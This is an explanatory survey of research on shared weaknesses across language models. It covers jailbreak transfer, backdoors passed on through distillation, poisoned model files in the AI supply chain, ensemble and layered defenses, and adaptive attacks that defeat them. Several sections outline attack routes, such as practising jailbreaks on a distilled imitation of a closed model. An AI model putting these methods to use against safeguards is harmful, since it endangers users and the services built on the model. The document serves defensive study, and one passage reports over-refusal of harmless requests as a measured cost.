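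These results come from one vendor whose models assessed people by how they played games, so they may not apply to tools that read resumes. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' plain-language summary, notes that developers are now building hiring tools with language models and agents.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues simulated employers using language models to screen applicants. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms had chosen people at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants ($0.75^{20}$) would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly selected language model, the figure was about 20 percent. If all the firms had used the same model, it would have been 75 percent. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion but left far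 more than independent choices would have. Some of the people with no interviews may have been unsuited to the job.

Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Stanford's HELM leaderboard |
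|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, on average | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also shared wrong answers more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. Two models on HELM, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9 percent of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public information that directly linked the two models.

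Random choice is a low standard for comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 80 percent of wrong answers to a question go to one option and 10 percent to each of the other two, two independent models that are both wrong will agree 66 percent of the time, which is higher than the HELM average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) addresses this by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options are. This test is stricter, but it may also remove some of the similarity that matters, since an option could be tempting because the models learned from the same text.

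Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in another way. Their measure compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

Suppose two models each answer 70 percent of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent and spread their errors evenly across the wrong options, they both give the right answer 49 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 3 percent of the time, so they agree by chance 52 percent of the time. If they actually agree 64 percent of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.25. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a confident answer from an uncertain one.

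Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. In the more accurate groups, the models' mistakes were more alike. This could be because better models get only the hardest questions wrong, but in a preliminary check, similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The study supports the findings of Kim and colleagues but is not fully independent of them, since both studies used the Hugging Face leaderboard.

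Models can fail together less often even as their mistakes become more similar. Suppose two models are each wrong on 30 percent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 8 percent. Their successors are each wrong on 5 percent and give the same wrong answer on 3 percent. Each new model shares 60 percent of its mistakes with the other, up from 27 percent, but the number of shared mistakes has fallen by more than half. Most users are better off, although a second model is now less likely to catch the first one's mistakes.

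Researchers have also found correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models' correlation did not fall when the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate models with that correlation would reduce the error variance by about 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if their errors were independent. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, however, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

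*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause. Unlike Kim and colleagues' study, the paper did not detect a higher correlation between models of the same family, though 15 models may be too few to detect a modest difference. These results suggest that choosing models from different companies is not enough to make their errors independent.

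### From shared mistakes to shared flaws

Different models can make the same mistakes because they were trained in similar ways. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and they sometimes train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic theory paper, cites Kuai and colleagues (2026) as finding that both practices make models from different families behave alike.

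If two models have learned the same false pattern, one input might exploit it in both. For example, several screening models might treat a certain phrase on a resume as strong evidence of skill. An applicant who discovered the phrase could use it with every employer that relied on those models. The false pattern would cause correlated errors in the models' ratings and would also be a vulnerability.

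But many correlated mistakes give an attacker nothing to exploit. Several models may misidentify the person in a blurred photograph because the picture contains too little information. If they all get the same chemistry question wrong, that doesn't help an attacker make them reveal confidential messages. Two models may also give the same wrong answer for different reasons, so an input designed to mislead one may have no effect on the other.

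Models can show a low correlation on ordinary questions and still share an exploitable flaw. If a shared flaw affected one input in a million, a test of 12,032 random questions would have only about a 1.2 percent chance of including such an input, but an attacker could search for one. A more direct test is to develop an attack against one model and try it on the others.

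## How one attack can work on many AI models

One attack can reach many AI products in three ways. The products may send requests to the same model. They may use different models that share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data or a teacher model. Or they may use unrelated models that depend on the same supporting code. Switching to another company's model removes the exposure from a shared model. It may also remove the exposure from shared training, but the exposure from shared code remains.

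### One model behind many products

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications that together affect billions of people in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. A fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it, which makes the model a single point of failure. Developers and regulators also struggle to test a model for so many uses before its release, and repairing it later disrupts the services built on it.

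Whether an attack on a model harms a product built on it depends on the instructions, filters and data connections that the product adds. An input that makes the model ignore its instructions might produce only a rude answer from a shop's chatbot, but it might make an assistant that can read and send e-mail leak private messages. A filter in another product might block the same input. The number of products that use a model is therefore an upper limit on how many an attack can harm, just as the number of Windows machines was an upper limit on how many a Windows worm could infect.

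A company that runs one model for all its customers can block a new attack for everyone at once, whereas Windows users in 2003 each had to install a patch. A faulty change would also reach everyone at once, as CrowdStrike's update did. Organizations that download a model and run it themselves have to replace their own copies, so an old flaw can remain in some copies for years.

### Why attacks transfer

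An attack transfers when it is made for one model but also works on another. Much of the recent research concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to give answers its safety training should prevent. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a jailbreak generated for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that also worked on a model with a different architecture and only 125 million parameters.

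Transfer matters most for models whose developers keep the weights secret. A universal jailbreak is text that works with almost any harmful request. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) says that attackers had no way to create one by querying a large closed model. But they could develop one on an open model and then try the same text on the closed one.

Researchers first observed transfer in image classifiers. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues reported that a slightly altered picture that misled one classifier could also mislead another. Papernot and colleagues used this effect in 2016 to attack models they could not inspect. In 2017 Liu and colleagues extended the work to much larger models.

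*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two early explanations of why attacks transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) identified properties of the data that lead attacks to transfer between some simple kinds of model. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that different models tend to learn similar "non-robust features," patterns that help a model answer correctly on ordinary data but that a small change can reverse. For example, if the cat photographs in a collection contain a faint texture that the dog photographs lack, two teams who train separate models on the collection may both produce models that rely on the texture. An attacker who adds it to a picture of a dog can then mislead both models, even though neither team copied the other.

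Bengio and colleagues write that today's models may share vulnerabilities because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether such similarity predicts when a jailbreak that works on one model will also work on another. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, and each model answered each of the resulting 10,329 inputs ten times. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help they gave. The average of the ten scores measured a jailbreak's strength, and the highest determined whether it had succeeded.

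To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts. A language model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers, and prompts with similar lists are neighbors. The researchers found the 100 nearest neighbors of every prompt in each model. If $A$ is the set of neighboring pairs in one model and $B$ is the set in another, the similarity of the two models is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

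If two models share 50 of their 100 neighbors for every prompt, their combined lists contain 150 different neighbors, so their similarity is 50/150, or one third. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure does not simply reflect whether the models refuse the same requests.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength against one predicted its success against the other. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so low similarity does not guarantee safety. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models were that large. Those six form only 15 pairs, and three of the six models were versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters.

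Angell and colleagues then made some models more alike by training a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added some of the student's own refusals so that it would keep its safety training. Jailbreaks developed on the student then worked better against the teacher. The researchers tested only three pairs, but the result is better evidence that similarity helps jailbreaks transfer than the correlation alone. It also means that attackers can train an imitation of a closed model on its harmless answers and practice on the imitation in private, even if the closed model refuses every harmful request.

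### When attacks fail to transfer

Angell and colleagues call the transfer of attacks between models inconsistent and unpredictable, especially against models with extensive safety training. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that images that jailbreak a model often fail after a developer fully fine-tunes it (trains all of its weights further for a particular use). But the paper's own attack, developed against many randomly altered copies of the original model, transferred well to fine-tuned versions. The earlier failures therefore came partly from the choice of attack, and the fine-tuned models still shared weaknesses with the original.

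*One Leak Away* (2025) found the same kind of inheritance in language models. It tested jailbreaks developed on several pretrained models against five fine-tuned descendants of each. The jailbreaks worked significantly better on descendants of the model they were developed on than on descendants of unrelated models. A company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps its own version secret is therefore still exposed to jailbreaks developed on the public one.

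Whether an attack transfers also depends on its form. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* finds cases where attacks through a model's input transfer to other models but attacks on its internal representations do not. This is probably because two models can represent the same prompts as similar but use different coordinates, as two maps of a city can show the same streets on different grids. Both models process a sentence's meaning in much the same way, but a change to particular internal numbers is useful only in the model it was made for. Similarly, a memory address from one randomized copy of a program is useful only in that copy.

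### What a student learns from its teacher

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can give models from different companies something in common. DeepSeek, for example, trained Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on the outputs of its own R1 model. Whether a model trained this way also acquires the other model's weaknesses depends on the weakness and the training method.

Ordinary mistakes seem to pass easily from a teacher model to its students. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that students copied their teachers' errors disproportionately, and that this effect grew as training relied more heavily on the teacher. Random controls often matched or exceeded the accuracy gains attributed to distillation. A shared teacher could therefore make its students' mistakes more alike without making the students much more accurate.

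Backdoors are harder to pass on. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), the teacher models refused to answer almost every time the input contained the trigger. Student models trained on the teachers' written output inherited little of the backdoor, but those trained on the teachers' scores for each possible next word could inherit much more, because the scores contain more information than the written words.

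Even when a student acquires a backdoor, the teacher may not be the source. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) distilled backdoored teachers into smaller students using 3,000 prompts, of which 150 contained the trigger. It also trained comparison students in a way that separated the teacher's contribution from that of the poisoned prompts. In the Llama and Gemma families, the comparison students learned one kind of backdoor almost as well, so the teacher added little. In the Qwen family, the teacher was essential. Two developers who use the same poisoned dataset could therefore end up with the same backdoor, even if their teachers are different.

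A model can pass a trait to another model through training data that appears unrelated to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025), a teacher model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them came to prefer owls too, although nothing in the data mentioned owls. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. Inspecting the training data is therefore a poor safeguard when a developer distills one version of a model into another, but such hidden signals should not carry traits from Claude to a Qwen model, since their base models differ. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* also found that students could pick up a teacher's behavior on benchmarks from number sequences, so the effect is not limited to preferences.

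Teachers can also pass on strengths. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) began with a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On four tests, attacks on this model succeeded between 54 and 80 percent of the time. Training it on stronger teachers' analyses of attacks lowered those rates substantially, while training it on its own analyses helped only a little. If many developers used the same strong teacher, their models might each be harder to attack but could still share any weakness the teacher's analyses missed.

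### Counting the attacks needed to break a pool

Tests of a single model don't reveal how many weaknesses it shares with others, and tests of transfer usually measure how many models one input can break. A real attacker may have several inputs and use whichever works. To cover this case, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure of the weaknesses shared across a pool of models in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is the smallest number of distinct attack inputs that together break a chosen share of the pool, divided by the number of models in it.

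Suppose a pool has $M$ models, and let $C(x')$ be the set of models that the attack input $x'$ breaks. If up to a share $\delta$ of the models may survive, then

$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\,\min_V\left\{|V| : \left|\bigcup_{x'\in V} C(x')\right| \geq (1-\delta)M\right\},$$

where $V$ is a set of inputs the attacker is allowed to use. With eight models and $\delta = 0$, the attacker has to break all eight. If a single input can do that, SAR is one eighth, or 0.125. If every model needs a separate input, SAR is 1. It is also 1, by definition, if no number of inputs can break enough of the pool. The lowest possible value depends on the number of models, so SAR is easiest to interpret when the pools being compared are the same size.

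SAR can fall even if no individual model becomes easier to attack. Suppose an attacker has four inputs to use against four models, and each input breaks a different model. After the models learn from the same teacher, one input breaks all four and the other three break none. Each model is still vulnerable to one of the four inputs, but the attacker now needs one input instead of four to break them all, so SAR drops from 1 to 0.25. Similarly, in the earlier loss formula, making machines more alike left the average loss unchanged but raised the chance of losing everything.

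Calculating SAR is a version of the set-cover problem, which involves finding the fewest sets that together include every item on a list. Here the items are models, and each input corresponds to the set of models it breaks. If the inputs don't have to break every model, this is a partial set-cover problem. No known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly. There are also far too many possible inputs to list, and researchers learn which models an input breaks only by trying it.

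Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a greedy procedure. They search for one input that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. If the search breaks none of the remaining models, they attack one of them alone and drop it if that fails too. They stop when they have broken enough models or have none left to try.

Taking the largest available group at each step can waste inputs. Imagine six models and three inputs:

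| Input | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 |
| Q | 4, 5, 6 |
| R | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

P and Q are enough to break all six models, so the true SAR is 2/6, or 0.33. The greedy procedure starts with R because R breaks four models, but it then needs both P and Q to break models 1 and 6, so its estimate is 3/6, or 0.5.

There is a limit to how large this error can be. Let $k^*$ be the smallest number of inputs that would break the required number of models, $\tau$. At each step, at least one of those $k^*$ inputs must break a share $1/k^*$ or more of the models still required. Suppose the search always finds an input that breaks at least a fraction $\alpha$ as many models as the best possible input would. The number of models still required then shrinks at each step by a factor of $1-\alpha/k^*$ or less, so after $t$ steps it is at most

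$$\tau\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{k^*}\right)^t.$$

Once this is below 1, no more models are required. From this, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues show that the number of inputs the procedure uses, $\hat{k}$, satisfies

$$k^* \leq \hat{k} \leq \left(1+\frac{\ln\tau}{\alpha}\right)k^*.$$

For eight models and a perfect search ($\alpha = 1$), the estimate can be at most 3.1 times the true number. If the search is half as good, the limit rises to 5.2 times. The estimate is never too low, so a pool may be easier to break than it appears. Nobody can observe $\alpha$, because that would require knowing the best possible input. The authors therefore treat the formula as a guide to where errors come from, not as a guarantee about their results.

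### What happened to SAR after distillation

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on three pools of 20 small classifiers that recognize handwritten digits. In the least diverse pool, the classifiers differed only in their random starting weights. The second pool also varied the training data and methods, and the third added different architectures. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 5 percent of full brightness, the third pool had a substantially higher SAR than the other two. Some of that difference may come from the third pool's architectures being harder to attack individually, since SAR also rises when a model resists every input.

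Next, they trained 20 diverse classifiers on 240,000 digits labeled by a single teacher. The number of attacks needed to break 85 percent of the classifiers fell substantially, although their individual robustness hardly changed.

The main experiments used language models. The researchers trained a pool of six models and a pool of eight on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and then trained the same models on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. Five of the six models in the smaller pool were Qwen models and the other was a Llama model. The eight came from five developers. The attacks added text to 100 harmful requests, and a separate classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the averages, with SAR equal to the number of inputs divided by six or eight:

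| Pool | Inputs needed to break every model | SAR for every model | SAR for half the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, original | 5.408 | 0.676 | 0.255 |
| Eight models, after DeepSeek-R1 | 4.072 | 0.509 | 0.186 |
| Eight models, after Claude as well | 3.824 | 0.478 | 0.175 |
| Six models, original | 3.258 | 0.543 | 0.203 |
| Six models, after DeepSeek-R1 | 3.072 | 0.512 | 0.202 |
| Six models, after Claude as well | 1.728 | 0.288 | 0.168 |

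By the end, SAR for every model had fallen by 29 percent in the pool of eight and 47 percent in the pool of six. Most of the drop followed the DeepSeek training in the larger pool and the Claude training in the smaller one, so neither teacher was consistently worse. In the final pool of six, an attacker needed about one input on average to break half the models ($0.168 \times 6$).

When a third pool of ten small language models was trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs, SAR for 85 percent of the pool fell by 15.0 percent, while individual robustness, the share of attacks that a model resists, fell by 5.3 percent. SAR also dropped earlier, after 5 percent of the training data rather than 15 percent. Testing each model separately would have revealed the problem later and made it look smaller.

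### How far to trust the SAR results

The results all point in the same direction, so it is plausible that a shared teacher gives models shared weaknesses. But the experiments compare each pool with its own earlier state, so the fall in SAR could partly be an effect of further training. A better comparison would be a second pool given the same amount of training, with a different teacher for each model. If SAR fell less in that pool, the shared teacher would be the likely reason. The Claude training also came after the DeepSeek training on the same models, so its effect is hard to separate from that of longer training.

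*aiXamine* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why distillation in the style of DeepSeek-R1 might weaken each model on its own. The students learn to copy the teacher's exact text and get no correction on text they write themselves, which the paper argues leaves them poorly calibrated. This matters for SAR because a single model can have a large effect on the score. Suppose one of six models resists every attack for a certain request, so SAR for breaking all six is 1. If training makes that model vulnerable and two inputs are now enough to break the whole pool, SAR drops to 0.33, even if the other five models have not changed.

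The original six models are also an awkward baseline because, according to the paper's appendix, they were base models without safety training. They may sometimes have failed to give harmful answers because they were bad at following instructions. Training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs could have made them better at answering any request, including harmful ones.

The estimates depend on the attack as well as the models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report the same trends with other attack methods, but a better search could lower any of the figures. In the pool of eight, the average before distillation was 5.408 inputs. Even with a perfect search, the true average could be as low as 1.8 under the formula. After the DeepSeek training, the range is 1.3 to 4.1. The two ranges overlap, so the formula alone cannot establish that the true number fell. The greedy procedure is unlikely to be that inaccurate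 on so few models, and the quality of the search is probably the larger source of error.

The researchers also had full access to every model, which outsiders don't have for leading commercial systems. None of the pools included such a system, and pools of six to ten models are weak evidence about a market with hundreds. SAR gives every model equal weight. If one model in a pool of eight has 90 percent of the users, an attacker who breaks only that model does more harm than one who breaks the other seven. SAR also doesn't measure the effort of finding an input, and a single input that breaks all eight models may take longer to find than eight separate inputs that break one each.

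The paper is a preprint with no sign of completed peer review, and the researchers plan to release their code only after a review period. It is inconsistent on some details, such as whether the Claude model is Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.5. One additional test compared original models on 25 requests with their distilled descendants on 22 separately selected requests. These problems don't explain why SAR fell in all three pools, but they are good reasons to wait for someone else to repeat the work before relying on the size of the effect.

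### Shared model files and supporting code

An attacker may be able to compromise a computer without misleading a model. Developers download models as files, and some file formats can contain code that runs when a program loads the model.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged. Some had unsafe files, and others had backdoors or hidden operations that run when the model is in use. The researchers searched for these models in four places:

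| Where flagged models appeared | Extent |
|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 models in 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | 185 packages from projects that referred to 68 models |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 419 descendants of 136 models |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 models in 1,239 applications |

One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, appeared in all four. It had been downloaded more than 655,000 times and was used in 449 GitHub projects and 82 applications. Developers had also fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to a safer file format. Nguyen and colleagues also analyzed recurring patterns in the code that used flagged models, and found no sign that developers checked where a model came from or made it safe before loading it.

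These counts measure exposure, and break-ins are probably much rarer. A flagged file does no harm if nobody loads it, and the most-referenced model was one that Hugging Face uses for testing. The evidence that flaws pass from one model to its descendants is also incomplete. The scanner had flagged 43 of the 419 descendants, about 10 percent. By April 2025 it had covered 1.4 million model repositories, and 16,977 flagged models would be about 1 percent of those. The difference suggests that descendants often inherit unsafe files, but developers who choose a flagged model may also be less careful in other ways.

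Flaws can recur in AI software even when nobody copies a file. In Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, the subject is the software that trains models, runs them and connects them to other tools. The researchers examined 688 projects and found 251 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, all in just 18 of them. For 232, the public reports explained how an attacker could trigger the flaw. Several kinds came up repeatedly:

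| Type of flaw | Vulnerabilities | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that exhaust a model server's resources | 16 | 4 |
| Ways around access controls | 13 | 4 |
| Fetching web addresses chosen by an attacker | 11 | 7 |
| Unsafe loading of model files | 9 | 5 |

Different teams probably make these mistakes because their programs have to do the same jobs. For example, LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, two separate tools for fine-tuning models, both let a user supply an add-on for a model and loaded it without a proper safety check. LLaMA-Factory passed the add-on directly to the loading function, while ms-swift first put the add-on's location into a command and ran the command. A search for copied code could easily have missed this shared flaw.

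Dong and colleagues built a system of AI agents that takes a known vulnerability and looks for its equivalent elsewhere. Starting from eight known cases, it searched 20 projects and reported 31 possible flaws, of which 24 were real. With a further case study, it found more than 20 previously unreported vulnerabilities, 11 of which developers had acknowledged by the time of the paper. The system missed 45 candidates, mostly because it stopped before inspecting all the relevant files, so the true number of recurring flaws is probably higher.

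Using several models does not protect an organization from a flaw in the supporting code they share. If a company sends requests to three providers through one gateway, such as LiteLLM, an attacker who compromises the gateway can read all the requests, whichever model answers them. Apache and nginx had the same problem when both relied on OpenSSL. Separately written tools with similar flaws, such as LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, give somewhat more protection, because an attacker has to work out a new route to the flaw in each one. But the agents built by Dong and colleagues did much of that work automatically. The researchers want maintainers to check their own projects whenever a flaw is disclosed in a similar one, before attackers look for it there.

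## Whether using several AI models stops an attacker who adapts

An organization that relies on one AI model can lose everything the model controls to a single jailbreak. Adding a model from another company can make an attack harder or easier, depending on how the organization uses the two models. An attacker who knows about the second model can also design an attack to get past both.

### Which models the attacker has to break

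If organizations each use a different model, an attack made for one model affects only the organization that uses it, unless the attack transfers to other models. An attacker who wants to harm all the organizations has to break every model, but using different models doesn't make any one of them harder to break.

A single system can instead require several models to agree before it acts. For example, a payment assistant might send money only if two models classify the request as genuine. An attacker who wants the money has to fool both models, but one who only wants to block payments has to fool just one.

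A system may also send each request to one of several models, perhaps the cheapest available. If every model can read the same files, an attacker who wants them needs to compromise only one model.

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt breaks a given model, and suppose it is the same for two models. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two results. For yes-or-no results like these, the correlation is $P(\text{both}) - p^2$ divided by $p(1-p)$. Rearranging gives the chance that one attempt breaks both:

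$$P(\text{both}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

If an attack has probability $p$ of breaking each of two models, and the results have correlation $r$, the chance that it breaks both is $P(\text{both}) = p^2 + rp(1-p)$. With $p = 0.1$ and $r = 0.6$, this is $0.01 + 0.054$, or 6.4 percent, compared with 1 percent if the results were independent. The chance of breaking at least one model is $2p - P(\text{both})$.

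| Chance that one attempt succeeds | One model | Two models, $r = 0$ | Two models, $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models must agree | 10% | 1% | 6.4% |
| Either model is enough | 10% | 19% | 13.6% |

When a system may use any of several models, each added model gives an attacker another model to attack. If each of five independent models has a 10 percent chance of breaking, the chance that at least one breaks is 41 percent. If the system picks a model at random and the attacker gets only one try, the risk stays at 10 percent, but attackers can usually try again.

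Repeated attempts also weaken the protection gained by requiring models to agree. If every attempt has the same 10% chance of breaking a single model, an attacker needs 10 attempts on average to break one model and 100 to break two independent models at once. If the models' failures have a correlation of 0.6, the average falls to about 16, and an attacker who learns from failed attempts will need fewer.

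The attacker can also look for inputs that exploit what the models have in common, so a correlation measured on ordinary attacks may be too low. Charney said of Windows and Linux that one attack can have a branch for each system. Similarly, a single document could contain a passage aimed at each model. The SAR measure of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues lets the attacker use a separate input for each model, so it better suits the case of different organizations.

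### Tests with several models

The most favorable result comes from *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026), which tested malicious add-ons for AI coding agents. Of more than 1,000 payloads, 144 got past Claude Sonnet, 180 got past GLM and 219 got past MiniMax, but only 17, or 1.6 percent, got past all three. If the models had missed payloads independently, about 5 would have gotten past all three, so their failures were correlated but still different enough for combining the models to help. However, the collection of payloads was fixed, so these counts don't show how many more an attacker could get through by revising each one until all three models accepted it.

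*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested committees of five to seven different models against an adaptive attack. The committees lowered the attack's success rate by 47 to 55 percentage points compared with the most vulnerable single model, a small version of Google's Gemma that failed 73.8 percent of the time. The attack therefore still succeeded against the committees about 19 to 27 percent of the time. GPT-4 and Claude-3 alone failed 42.9 to 45.7 percent of the time, so a committee's advantage over a good single model was much smaller. Committees of models from one family seemed to gain less, but the evidence for this is preliminary.

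A system that may use any of several models might gain some protection by hiding which one will answer. *False Floors* (2026) compared an attacker who had to choose one attack template for a pool of five models with one who knew which model would answer and could choose a template for it. Knowing the model initially raised the success rate by about 10 points, but when the researchers matched the settings of the runs, the gain depended on how they weighted the results. The better-informed attacker also set off fewer warnings, but only from GPT-5.4. These results are weak evidence that hiding the model slows an attacker.

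### Why earlier gains often vanished

Researchers combined defenses for image classifiers well before they did so for language models. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied three combinations and found that an adaptive attacker could defeat all of them with slight changes to the images. Later researchers trained the models in a group to differ from one another. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined one such group, and *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) reports that stronger attacks broke these designs. The 2022 paper also found that choosing a model at random for each input had given "a false sense of security." *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested a more recent design and found very little robustness.

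The original tests often used standard attack programs. These programs improve an input step by step, guided by a score that estimates how close the input is to success. Combining models can make the score misleading without removing the inputs that would succeed. An attacker who writes a new score for the whole combination can find those inputs.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in defenses for language models. They attacked 12 published defenses by proposing inputs, scoring the results and revising the inputs, using automated methods and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defenses were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. One defense, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, let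 through as few as 1 percent of standard attacks but more than 95 percent of the adaptive ones.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defense alone, so their results don't rule out a benefit from combining several. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defense could be beaten, not how long it would take. By their standard, a defense that falls to a cluster of processors in 24 hours isn't secure. That standard is sensible for a secret that has to last for years, but a day's delay is valuable if a provider can detect and block the attack within that time.

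### Attacks on a complete set of safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested attacks aimed at a combined defense of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. A harmful request succeeded only if it got past all seven. This is the agreement arrangement, although only one of the safeguards was a separate language model.

Researchers found that testing safeguards separately made the combination look better than it was. In separate tests, an attacker can write a different prompt for each safeguard, and the results show which harmful requests can get past each one. The formula for breaking two models applies only when both receive the same prompt. Neither method shows what happens when an attacker attacks the assembled system, because some safeguards change the text or instructions that later ones receive.

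The researchers attacked four pairs as units, and none did better than its stronger member alone. They also tested a set of six safeguards, without the separate language model. The strongest of the six let through 65 percent of attacks alone. The separate tests had predicted that the set would let through 47 percent, but it let through 57 percent, less than half of the expected improvement.

The separate model, which classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe, provided nearly all the protection. It cut the main attack's success rate from 74 percent to 3 percent. An attacker model that rewrote its own prompts still succeeded 19 percent of the time, despite having about a thirtieth of the search budget. Another safeguard, which blocks text that the model rates as improbable, stopped every attack that ended in a string of odd characters but none written in fluent sentences.

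Adding the other six safeguards to the classifier lowered the attack success rate from 3 percent to 2 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this test. But the share of harmless requests that went unanswered rose from 26 percent to 83 percent. These requests resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. On a second set of difficult but harmless requests, the full system refused 398 of 400.

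Using several checks can also help when all the agents run on the same model. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested a layered defense for medical AI agents that all ran on one Qwen model. An attacker who rewrote the malicious text up to five times succeeded in 54 to 84 percent of cases without the defense and 27 to 35 percent with it. A determined attacker could try many more rewrites and would probably succeed more often.

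*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that detectors based on independent signals, including disagreement between models, are harder to evade because an attacker has to get past all of them at once. The reasoning is sound if the signals are independent, but Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest that defenders should test this by attacking the complete system.

A check that uses no model may protect better than a second model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to make models reveal secrets in their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret, so choosing among the three would not have helped. Of the nine defenses tested, only a filter in ordinary application code prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works well when programmers know exactly what must not get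 out, but writing one that recognizes dangerous advice is much harder.

### Giving copies of one model different weaknesses

Artificial diversity has a counterpart for AI models. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that sells an image classifier for self-driving cars. A malicious buyer could experiment on their own car until they found an altered road sign that it misread, then leave the sign where other cars would pass. If all the cars had identical copies of the classifier, the sign would mislead them all.

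Training each copy of a model separately reduced the success rate of attacks developed on one copy and used on another to 6.5 percent in one test with traffic signs. A method that needs less computation reduced it to 0.5 percent. It leaves the main model unchanged and adds a component that draws the attacker's search toward errors found only in that copy. The protection weakened gradually when several buyers pooled their copies. The method also assumes that the attacker can't run thousands of tests on the victim's copy, which is reasonable for a stranger's car but not for a public chatbot. An attacker who learns to avoid the planted errors might succeed more often.

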